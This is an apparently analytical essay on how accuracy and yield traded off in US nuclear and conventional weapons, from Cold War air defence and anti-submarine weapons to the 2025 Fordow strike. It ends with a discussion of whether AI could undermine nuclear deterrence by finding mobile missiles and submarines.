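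In November 2026 a Senate committee's draft spending bill added $77 million for a bomb called the B94, the first new American bomb designation in decades. Trevithick thinks it is probably the NDS-A, but nobody has confirmed this. The same draft also raises funding for the budget line that contains the NDS-A, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The B94 money could therefore be for the next stage of the NDS-A or for a different bomb. Congress had not passed the bill by 2 December. A separate Senate bill would authorise up to two new or modified nuclear weapons.

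### Whether precise warheads deter or tempt

Lieber and Press argue that accurate low-yield weapons would better deter a weaker country from using nuclear weapons when it is losing a conventional war to the United States. Such a country might use one or two to force a halt, as NATO planned to do if it was losing to the Soviet Union. Its leaders might doubt that an American president would reply with weapons that kill millions, but they would have less reason to doubt a reply that destroyed their remaining missiles and killed few civilians.

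Critics agree that such weapons are easier to use, and this worries them. Ludvik writes that the prospect of destroying an arsenal with few civilian deaths makes a first strike much more attractive, especially in a crisis. An opponent can see this too, and may fire before it loses its weapons. Kristensen and colleagues fear that Russian commanders may feel they have to act on an alarm that turns out to be false, because Russia's radars give 15 minutes' warning or less, against about 30 for the United States. Low yield does not reduce this risk, because radar cannot show whether an approaching Trident carries one 8-kt warhead or several of 90 kt.

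The disagreement is over whether an opponent fears American retaliation for a nuclear attack more than an American first strike. The same weapon causes both fears, and the balance between them probably differs from one opponent to another. A country with a few missiles and a powerful enemy at its border has the most reason to fear a disarming attack, and it is also the country that Lieber and Press most want to deter.

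They accept that counterforce weapons may set off arms races, but think restraint would achieve little, because the sensors and precise weapons that threaten nuclear forces are also the basis of conventional military power, and the United States will keep improving them. *Proceedings November 2023* (2023), from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that favours counterforce, makes the stronger claim that Russia and China were expanding their arsenals well before the current American modernisation. The timing supports this for the new American missiles and bombers, but less so for the fuze, which entered service in 2009, years before China began digging its large new silo fields.

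The expansion has continued, whatever started it. Military stockpiles worldwide held about 130 more warheads in January 2026 than a year earlier, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could deploy up to 60 per cent more warheads by adding them to its existing missiles and bombers.

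Lieber and Press have also narrowed their claims about precision. In the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), they call the American doctrine of aiming only at military targets "a costly fiction". A massive retaliation against Russia or China would hit cities and kill millions, even if the formal targets were all military. Their case for nearly clean nuclear attacks therefore applies to a few strikes on a small arsenal, such as North Korea's, and hardly at all to a war between the largest powers.

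The argument continues in Washington. On 24 November 2026 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for smaller arsenals, published an article by Conor Donlevy that calls new tactical nuclear weapons a strategic blunder.

Stronger countries have several times considered destroying a small nuclear power's weapons, and Ludvik finds that none of those crises ended in such a disarming attack. He credits conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography, and notes that the would-be attackers strongly preferred conventional weapons. Fear of fallout was therefore at most one of several restraints, and removing it might change less than either side expects. But none of those leaders could have chosen a nuclear weapon that promised few civilian deaths, so we cannot tell from these cases what they would have done with one.

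## Guided conventional weapons in jobs once given to nuclear ones

In 1961 weapons for shooting down aircraft made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). Most had yields of a few kilotons. The Navy put similar warheads on anti-submarine rockets and torpedoes. These weapons are a good test of the compensation view because their supporters argued openly that a nuclear explosion would make up for inaccuracy, and guided conventional weapons later took over much of their work.

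### Shooting down bombers

Anti-aircraft gunners in the Second World War fired thousands of shells for each heavy bomber they shot down. Dougherty's *Beast in the Machine* (2026) puts the average cost to German gunners of shooting one down at $106,976, about the price of the bomber. Shells could not follow an aircraft that changed course. The US Army first tried to solve this problem with guidance rather than a larger explosion. It commissioned studies of a guided missile in 1945, as Moeller (1995) recounts in *Vigilant and Invincible*. It deployed the result, Nike Ajax, with a conventional warhead in 1954.

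*History of the Nike Hercules Weapon System* (Cagle, 1973) describes a different weakness in Nike Ajax. A battery could engage only one aircraft at a time, and its radar could not separate bombers flying close together. If the gaps between them were wider than the warhead's lethal radius, a missile that flew into the middle of the group might destroy nothing. In 1952 the Army asked for a study of an atomic warhead, which led to Nike Hercules. This missile entered service in 1958 with nuclear yields of 2 to 40 kt, depending on the version, and its main job was to destroy a formation with one shot. It could also carry a conventional warhead for use against single aircraft, and the same radars guided it with either warhead.

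The radar could not separate the bombers, which was a form of target-location error, and to that extent the nuclear warhead did make up for inaccuracy. But even with perfect radar and guidance, a battery with conventional warheads would have had to shoot down the bombers one by one, so the number of targets was a separate reason for a nuclear warhead.

The Air Force's Air Defense Command, which was responsible for defending the United States against bombers, also saw several advantages in arming its fighters with atomic bombs. Its *Nuclear Weapons in the Air Defense System* lists a high chance of a kill, a good chance of destroying the enemy's bomb as well as the bomber carrying it, a need for fewer fighters, and a deterrent effect. In January 1952 the command asked for a weapon with a kill probability close to 100 per cent, even against bombers that dodged or used countermeasures. Stopping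 nine bombers in ten would have been a great success in 1944, but against 100 bombers with atomic bombs it would have let ten through.

The command first wanted its fighters to drop existing atomic bombs on the bombers. In June 1953 an Air Force study rejected this because a free-falling bomb had practically no chance against an aircraft that manoeuvred. A nuclear warhead could destroy a bomber from farther away than a conventional one could, but it still had to be aimed.

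Genie, the unguided rocket that the Air Force put on its fighters in 1957, is the clearest case of a nuclear blast making up for a lack of guidance. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Heyday of Nuclear Air Defense* (2012), Bright explains that American leaders chose a simple rocket with a 1.5-kt warhead because they did not want to wait for Nike Hercules or for Bomarc, a long-range Air Force missile. According to MAPS Air Museum's *AIR 2 Genie* (2024), the designers left out guidance to keep the rocket simple and reliable, since the blast would make precise accuracy unnecessary. The museum gives a lethal radius of about 300 m.

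With a CEP of 150 m, that radius gives a kill probability of 0.94. By the cube-root rule, 15 kg of high explosive on the same rocket would have had a lethal radius of about 6.5 m and roughly one chance in 800 of a kill. To match Genie, it would have needed a CEP of about 3 m. Metal fragments reach farther than blast, so a real conventional missile could miss by somewhat more and still destroy its target. The order of events resembles that of Atlas. Bright writes that nuclear weapons were too big and heavy for this use in 1951, and the Air Force accepted an unguided rocket once it could have a small warhead.

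The table compares Genie with the other weapons. The yields are outside estimates, and some sources disagree. For Bomarc, Cochran and colleagues give 400 to 500 kt, but Bright's later figure of 6.5 kt is based on declassified documents.

| Weapon | Target | Guidance | Yield | Left American service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | bombers | none | 1.5 kt | 1986 |
| Nuclear Falcon | bombers | homing | 0.5 kt | 1972 |
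| Bomarc | bombers | from the ground, then its own radar | 6.5 kt | 1972 |
| Nike Hercules | bomber formations | from the ground | 2–40 kt | 1974 (home defence) |
| ASTOR torpedo | submarines | by wire | 11 kt | mid-1970s |
| ASROC rocket | submarines | none | about 10 kt | about 1989 |
| SUBROC rocket | submarines | inertial | 5 or 200 kt | about 1989 |

Genie was the only unguided weapon of the four air-defence weapons, but it had a lower yield than Bomarc or Nike Hercules, so poor guidance did not determine yield among them. The Falcon missile fits the compensation view better, since it could home on its target and had only a third of Genie's yield. But its warhead weighed just 50 pounds because the missile was small, and the Air Force wanted it because the F-102 fighter could not carry Genie.

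These weapons would also have exploded over the United States or its neighbours. In July 1957 five officers stood in the Nevada desert while a Genie exploded 18,000 feet above them, to show the public that such an explosion was safe for people on the ground. Inaccuracy was one reason for making air-defence warheads nuclear, but it did not require high yields, because a kiloton or two was enough.

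Bright explains that the United States gave up these weapons at home because Soviet missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat, and because the war in Vietnam and new American ICBMs competed for the money. Better guidance was not the main reason. In Europe, where Soviet aircraft were still a danger, the Army replaced the nuclear-capable Nike Hercules during the 1980s with Patriot, a guided missile with a conventional warhead. According to the National Security Archive, senior defence officials had already hoped during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to meet a bomber attack with conventional weapons alone, but they did not realise how far the plans depended on nuclear ones.

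### Hunting submarines

A submarine keeps moving during the "dead time" between a ship detecting it and a weapon reaching it. At 25 knots, it covers about 770 m in one minute and 2.3 km in three, so a rocket that landed exactly on its aim point could still miss by that much. Naval Gazing (2020), a website on naval history, explains that nuclear weapons made up for this inaccuracy.

The dead time was longest for SUBROC, which a submarine fired at targets up to about 35 miles away. Naval Gazing's *Nuclear Weapons at Sea ASW Part 1* gives its warhead a yield of 200 kt and a lethal radius of about 2.5 miles, enough to catch a submarine that had been moving for several minutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *US Navy Instruction Confirms Retirement of Nuclear Tomahawk Cruise Missile* gives a yield of only 5 kt. If the cube-root rule roughly holds under water, the lethal radius at that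 yield would be about 0.7 miles, and a fast submarine could have moved out of range within two or three minutes. The larger yield fits the weapon's purpose better, but that does not prove it is correct.

The error came from the submarine's movement, so a more accurate rocket would have helped very little, but a weapon that could search for the submarine on arrival did help. A homing torpedo detects its target by sound and steers towards it, so it succeeds if it enters the water anywhere within its detection range. That range replaces the lethal radius in the kill-probability formula. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, notes that a homing torpedo may in theory cover the same volume of water as a nuclear depth charge.

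ASROC, a rocket launched from surface ships, could carry either a nuclear depth charge or a small homing torpedo. On submarines, the Mk 48, a homing torpedo with a conventional warhead, replaced the nuclear ASTOR in the mid-1970s. ASTOR's makers offered American allies converted ASTORs with homing systems and conventional warheads, but nobody bought them.

Some officials still wanted the nuclear weapons as insurance. The U.S. Naval Institute (1991) quotes one who thought an improved Mk 48 torpedo was promising but that future Soviet submarines might defeat it. The Navy nevertheless began to give up its nuclear ASROC and SUBROC anti-submarine rockets and its nuclear Terrier anti-aircraft missiles in 1989. An admiral cited budget pressure and the weapons' limited value in defending the fleet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). He did not mention better torpedoes, although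 they made the decision easier.

### From bridges in Vietnam to shelters in Iraq

Bombing went through a similar change. From 1965 American aircraft flew more than 800 sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam without bringing it down for good. In May 1972 a small force did so with laser-guided bombs. An airman shines a laser on the target, a sensor in the bomb's nose detects the reflected light, and small fins steer the bomb towards it. The bomb corrects its errors until it hits, whereas an ICBM warhead depends on measurements the missile made in its first few minutes of flight.

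Precise guidance did not immediately make nuclear warheads unnecessary. Cochran and colleagues list a nuclear warhead for Walleye, a television-guided bomb, and the United States kept that version through most of the 1970s. Officials had to decide to use accuracy as a substitute for nuclear weapons. They did so mainly because of Europe, where NATO expected to be outnumbered and planned to use nuclear weapons early if its defences failed.

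In the mid-1970s a Pentagon research programme, which had Albert Wohlstetter leading one of its panels, concluded that conventional weapons with a miss distance near zero might do some jobs previously assigned to nuclear ones. Harold Brown, defense secretary from 1977, and his research chief, William Perry, made this part of a strategy to offset Soviet numbers with American technology. Perry aimed to see every important target on the battlefield, hit any target that could be seen, and destroy any that could be hit. One programme under this strategy, Assault Breaker, combined an airborne radar that could find tank columns far behind the front with missiles that released guided submunitions over them. It led to the radar aircraft and the long-range Army missile that American forces used in the 1991 Gulf War.

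The Air Force's best-known comparison comes from that war. In an official account published in September 1991, it stated that hitting a target the size of an aircraft shelter could take 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and 300 in Vietnam, while in Iraq an F-117 stealth aircraft could do it with one laser-guided bomb.

As a rough check with the kill-probability formula, the three figures correspond to CEPs of about 2,100, 380 and 22 feet if the shelter is a circle with a radius of 40 feet and the planner wants a 0.9 chance of at least one hit. The first is close to the 1,800 feet that the Strategic Bombing Survey's results imply for daylight raids on Germany. A single bomb with a CEP of 2,100 feet would need a yield of about 750 kt for a 0.9 chance against one of the hard factories in RAND's 1952 study, while a laser-guided bomb contains less than half a ton of explosive.

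But the 750-kt bomb would wreck the whole factory and much of the surrounding city, while the laser-guided bomb would wreck one building. The Air Force's comparison also counts hits, not destroyed targets. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, studied a sample of Gulf War targets and reported in 1997 that aircraft had dropped at least two laser-guided bombs on each and four on average. Only about 8 per cent of the munitions used in the war were guided. Cloud and smoke could block the laser. The comparison also leaves out the tankers, escorts and jamming aircraft that helped bombers reach their targets, and it assumes that the attacker knew where the target was, which was not true of Iraq's mobile missiles.

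However, counting hits understates what precision can do. Once the CEP is smaller than the target, a crew can choose which part of the target to strike. Dougherty gives the example of an F-117 pilot who devastated Iraq's air-defence headquarters by putting a bomb down its central ventilation shaft. In such cases accuracy replaces explosive power because the weapon hits a weak point, an effect that the formula for lethal radius and CEP leaves out.

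### Sites too deep for conventional bombs

Perry's third aim, destroying whatever can be hit, is hardest to achieve underground. In *Nuclear Bunker Busters, Mini-Nukes, and the US Nuclear Stockpile*, Nelson (2003) wrote that precise conventional weapons could do many jobs that had until recently needed nuclear yields, but he put their limit at bunkers within about 10 m of the surface. A faster bomb goes deeper only up to a point, because at about a kilometre per second the impact pressure approaches the strength of the casing. Nelson thought no weapon could penetrate more than 10 to 20 m of dry rock and survive.

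A nuclear penetrator has the same limit but can send a shock much deeper. Nelson estimates that destroying something more than 100 m down would still take over 100 kt. The fallout would be severe, since even a 1-kt explosion must be 90 m deep for the ground to contain it. He estimates that fallout from a yield of W kilotons would kill anyone who stayed within an area of 3 × W^0.6 square kilometres, or about 48 square kilometres at 100 kt.

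On 22 June 2025 American B-2 bombers dropped twelve GBU-57s on Fordow, an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant inside a mountain, about 80 to 90 m below the surface by most estimates. The GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bomb, is the largest American conventional penetrator. It is usually credited with reaching about 60 m, although the depth depends heavily on the rock. Nelson's ceiling of 10 to 20 m dates from before the bomb existed. According to press reports before the attack, some defence officials doubted that conventional bombs could do more than collapse the tunnels and thought that destroying the plant completely might take a nuclear weapon.

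The planners used accuracy to overcome the depth of the complex. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said four days later that the crews had aimed six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts. At each shaft, the first bomb was to blow off a concrete cap that the Iranians had added, the next four were to fall down the shaft and explode inside the complex, and the sixth was a spare. A bomb that missed the shaft by a few metres would have had to penetrate the mountain. The raid involved more than 125 aircraft, and counts of bombs per target leave out this kind of support.

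Early accounts of the damage differed. The Defense Intelligence Agency judged in a preliminary assessment, which reporters obtained within days, that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by months. The director of the CIA said that rebuilding would take years, and in early July the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years. These estimates were for the whole programme, not Fordow alone. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, said that Fordow's centrifuges were no longer working because they are very sensitive to vibration, though his inspectors had not been inside to check.

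If Grossi was right, conventional bombs did what the attackers most needed without destroying every room. Nelson had similarly suggested that sealing the entrances to underground stores of chemical and biological weapons would be more sensible than a nuclear attack. The case for nuclear penetrators is stronger at Isfahan, another Iranian site with deeper tunnels. Caine reportedly told senators that the United States had not used its largest penetrators there because they would probably not have worked. A country that learns from Fordow can dig deeper and make its ventilation shafts harder to find or follow.

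With either kind of bomb, the attacker still needs to know what is inside the target. Before the attack Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade, and in the following weeks inspectors could not establish where all of it was. A nuclear warhead on Fordow would have destroyed more of the plant, but not any uranium that Iran had already moved.

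## What the case can teach about other weapons races, including AI

The compensation view is one instance of a general argument about weapons races, which has four premises:

1. Rivals want to produce a certain effect, such as destroying an opponent's missiles.
2. One capability, such as accuracy, limits how well they can do so.
3. They make up for the limit by expanding whichever other capability is cheapest to expand, such as yield.
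4. When the limit lifts, they stop relying on the substitute and change course.

If all four premises hold, an extreme weapon results from a weakness somewhere else, and rivals will give it up once they have fixed that weakness. The nuclear record supports some of them much better than others.

### How the premises fare

Rivals sometimes gave up the effect they wanted instead of compensating for inaccuracy. In 1941 the British Air Staff turned from bombing oil plants to bombing whole towns. The Teapot Committee accepted a missile that would usually miss a factory, and the Navy chose targets that Polaris could hardly miss. The assumption that a rival's goal stays fixed fits attacks on silos best, because an attacker that spares the silos leaves their missiles ready to fire.

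Accuracy was seldom the only limit. Planners were also unsure exactly where some targets were, and small missiles could not lift the heaviest warheads.

The third premise needs a measure of cost that doesn't depend on the outcome. Otherwise, whatever a government expanded counts as the cheapest option, and the premise can never be wrong. Genie fits the premise well, since a small nuclear warhead was available sooner than a guided missile. For the missile force as a whole, though, Wiesner and York judged that more missiles were a better buy than more yield. With Atlas, the prospect of light megaton warheads came first, and the Air Force then relaxed its demand for accuracy. "Rivals rely on whatever has become cheap" describes Atlas better than "rivals make up for what they lack".

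The last premise fits the evidence worst. The United States shed most of its megatonnage before its missiles were precise, and the Air Force used Minuteman II's better guidance to threaten harder targets at the same yield. Opponents also adapted to precision. Bracken (2020) writes in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* that since the 1990s nearly every nuclear power except the United States has come to prefer mobile missiles, because precise weapons can destroy anything at a fixed site.

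### Two rival lessons

One rival lesson is that discovering a weapon is possible creates demand for it. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 about 5 million times. Physicists discussed the hydrogen bomb before anyone had a use for it, but the United States later turned down bombs of 50 and 60 Mt that it could have built. People proposed weapons because they were possible, but someone with authority still had to approve them.

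MacKenzie's history of guidance suggests instead that organisations choose which limits to remove. Airlines stopped paying for more accuracy once they had enough, while the Air Force kept paying because accuracy gave it a mission that Polaris could not perform. This explains why customers facing the same physics made different choices. But it predicts little until one knows who controls the money, and Soviet missiles also became accurate under very different institutions.

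A forecaster applying these lessons in 1958, when Kistiakowsky reported that guidance was doing better than expected, would have reached different conclusions depending on the lesson. The general argument implied smaller warheads on the more accurate missiles, while the idea that possibility creates demand implied larger ones. A forecaster who looked at the organisations would have expected the Air Force to go after harder targets and the Navy to stay content with cities, which is closest to what happened to missiles in the 1960s. None of the lessons would have led a forecaster to expect total megatonnage to nearly halve in 1961 because one type of bomb left service.

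### Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons

Nobody appears to have tested the yield-to-accuracy analogy on AI. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons use other parts of the history. According to Grace, the usual comparison is with the chain reaction. A pile of fissile material goes quickly from nearly inert to extremely reactive as it grows, and AI might improve just as abruptly. That analogy doesn't involve the jump in explosive power.

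In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) likens the American lead in AI to the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He fears that China, unable to count on American restraint, may act first, perhaps by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and Taiwan's chip factories. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, draws on the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. It proposes that states likewise leave their AI projects open to sabotage, so that nobody can expect to win sole control of superintelligent AI.

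*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show where the nuclear comparison fails. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the value of winning exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the opponent, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of attacking. If I is small, a strike with an even chance of success pays only when victory is worth more than D. At π = 0.9 the threshold falls to a ninth of D, and at 0.99 to a ninety-ninth. When retaliation is certain, no prize is large enough, so both sides wait. The paper argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most work) lacks this brake, because the loser would have no second strike. Waiting would not make a catastrophe any less likely.

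That conclusion assumes that the winner could dominate even a nuclear-armed loser. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) questions this, arguing that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the race will not "rule the world", though it could win more wars in places that its rivals would not risk a nuclear war to defend.

Other authors doubt that AI and nuclear weapons are alike. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks AI resembles electricity more than a weapon, because it works through other equipment. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that rivals would find an AI breakthrough much harder to detect than a nuclear one. Aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test within weeks, but no equivalent method exists for detecting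 superintelligence.

### Whether AI could find hidden missiles

AI may also affect nuclear weapons directly, by making them easier to find. Greater accuracy has made silos vulnerable, but an attacker must also find mobile missiles and submarines. Bracken writes that in the Cold War there was "almost no way to kill moving targets short of massive barrage attacks", because satellites passed over only occasionally. He expects AI to combine drone video, satellite images, phone tracking and hacked computers into nearly continuous surveillance.

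Bracken compares this with the 1980s, when the United States had multiple warheads, better accuracy, plans for missile defence and skill at hunting submarines. Together, though not individually, these created a theoretical first-strike threat and led to dangerous practices in Moscow. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that nuclear powers that fear for their weapons could similarly move towards hair-trigger alert.

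Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, doubt that AI will end deterrence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in November 2025, they accepted that AI is well suited to searching for mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers in public, which supplies pictures for training AI. But the defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoys, driving its launchers faster or, in a crisis, attacking the satellites.

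AI can also help with hiding. Lonergan cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who expects AI to become a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective. The Modern War Institute article describes two hypothetical examples: underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine, and fake pictures inserted into a satellite feed.

Submarines are harder to find than launchers. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, sound becomes distorted over long distances, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. AI might combine sonar, magnetic readings and the faint wakes that radar satellites can sometimes detect to find them. But Winter-Levy argues that underwater drones have little endurance, that an opponent could sabotage sensors near its coast, and that a loudspeaker playing a recording can pass for a submarine. Missing a single submarine could ruin the attack,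 since one may carry as many as 200 warheads. Shanahan, an American general, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a reliable method of finding submarines could erode a country's confidence that it can retaliate, even if the method were never used.

The attacker must find everything at about the same time. If it has a 0.99 chance of finding each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, its chance of finding them all is 0.37. It also can't test an attack on every submarine at once, or try malware on an opponent's command network without seeming to start a war. Missiles could be tested, and the doubts about those tests in the 1980s concerned a tenth of the CEP. Cutting off the leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed, and Russia has a system designed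 to trigger retaliation if its leaders are dead.

Pimpale (2026) argues the opposite in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks the obstacles have mostly been cost, and that AI could remove them by automating engineering. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford enough radar satellites to watch every ocean, lasers that detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to shoot down any missiles that survived.

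Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, makes the attacker's task easier by assuming a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons. The attacker then has to find only a handful of submarines. Missiles from the attacker's submarines nearby could arrive in under 10 minutes, while Pimpale estimates that leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a reply.

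The US-Israeli war against Iran, which began early in 2026, offers some evidence about fast targeting, though not against a nuclear arsenal. With the help of an AI-enabled system called Maven, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). By late November they still had no conclusive result. Ferguson thinks reports exaggerated AI's part in the campaign, and he notes that the pace used up stocks of some weapons that would take many months to replace.

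### Whether defenders could keep up

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of neutralising a weapon divided by the cost of adding it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, defence is a losing strategy. He supposes that AI could cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while a lagging opponent still paid $1 million per missile.

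That example needs a hundredfold saving. He forecasts a tenfold one by the mid-2030s, which would only make the two prices equal, and his own evidence makes even that look ambitious. Research and administration account for between half and 70 per cent of spending at two rocket companies, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three if AI did all of that work for nothing. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and parts. He expects large savings there too, since a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Winter-Levy also says that attackers can add decoys more cheaply than defenders can add interceptors.

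The number of interceptors also matters. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If it fired four at each warhead, and their failures were independent, it would stop 96 per cent of the warheads it fired at, but it would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads. Against 200 warheads from one surviving submarine, it would need 800 interceptors and still let about eight warheads through. Interceptors in orbit could do better by hitting missiles before they release their warheads, which is partly why his plan calls for about 100,000 of them.

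The two sides come closest to agreement on speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that very rapid AI progress could create dangerous periods before other countries adapted. New satellites and sensors would be visible, but an opponent might never notice that the United States had become better at analysing data it already collected. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) shows how slowly the largest systems change. The first American Columbia-class submarine will take from 2020 to 2031 to build, and even modest changes to warheads usually take a decade.

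Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. An opponent could not build a new class of submarine in that time, but he concedes that tunnels and decoys take much less time. The leader would also have to stay ahead throughout, and Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at seven months. He expects such gaps to widen as AI helps to develop its successors.

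Countries could also respond in ways that preserve deterrence but make accidents more likely. Goldstein and Salib mention giving more people the authority to launch, or building systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. A desperate state could even threaten to damage the world's climate by exploding a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could stop.

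Part of the dispute is political. Many academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal achieves little, because the remaining tenth would devastate the attacker. American policy has long rested on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that takes the second view might therefore be tempted by a technology that could never disarm Russia completely.

### Whether precision would make large yields unnecessary

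Pimpale also argues that precision would weaken the moral barrier to a first strike. He repeats the compensation view and writes that, with errors of a few metres, very small warheads could destroy silos with little or no fallout. Such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. He thinks this makes a disarming strike more thinkable, but not technically easier.

His physics is sound for attacks on silos, but a 0.3-kt warhead would have to be about eight times as accurate as Trident II. The history is also less encouraging than he suggests, since the United States put 455-kt warheads on Trident II when the missile was already accurate. Lieber and Press, whose work he cites, do not expect a large attack on Russia or China to spare civilians.

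Ferguson rejects the broader hope that AI will make war less deadly. He expects more accurate weapons to kill more soldiers, and cites the exceptionally high death rate at the front in Ukraine. His evidence concerns drones and other conventional weapons, so it applies only indirectly to nuclear attacks.

Mobile launchers are a harder problem for the low-yield argument. A launcher keeps moving after its last sighting, so the attacker may have to destroy everything in the area it could have reached. The table assumes that the launcher can drive at 40 km/h in any direction and that a blast overpressure of 5 psi disables it. The table then gives the smallest number of warheads whose combined 5 psi area equals the area the launcher could have reached.

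| Time since last sighting | Area within reach | 100 kt | 8 kt | 0.3 kt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | 45 | 240 | 2,150 |
| 10 minutes | 140 km² | 5 | 27 | 240 |

Overlap between the explosions would raise these numbers, and confining the launcher to roads would lower them. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples them, which is why driving faster is such an easy defence. A single 0.3-kt warhead would be certain to reach the launcher only if the last sighting was less than about 40 seconds old when it exploded. Better aim does not change any of these figures. Small warheads would work against moving launchers only if AI could track each launcher until impact and the warhead could steer towards it. In Pimpale's surprise-attack scenario, the launchers would still be in their garrisons, where precise low-yield warheads could destroy them, but in a crisis many would already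 be on the road.
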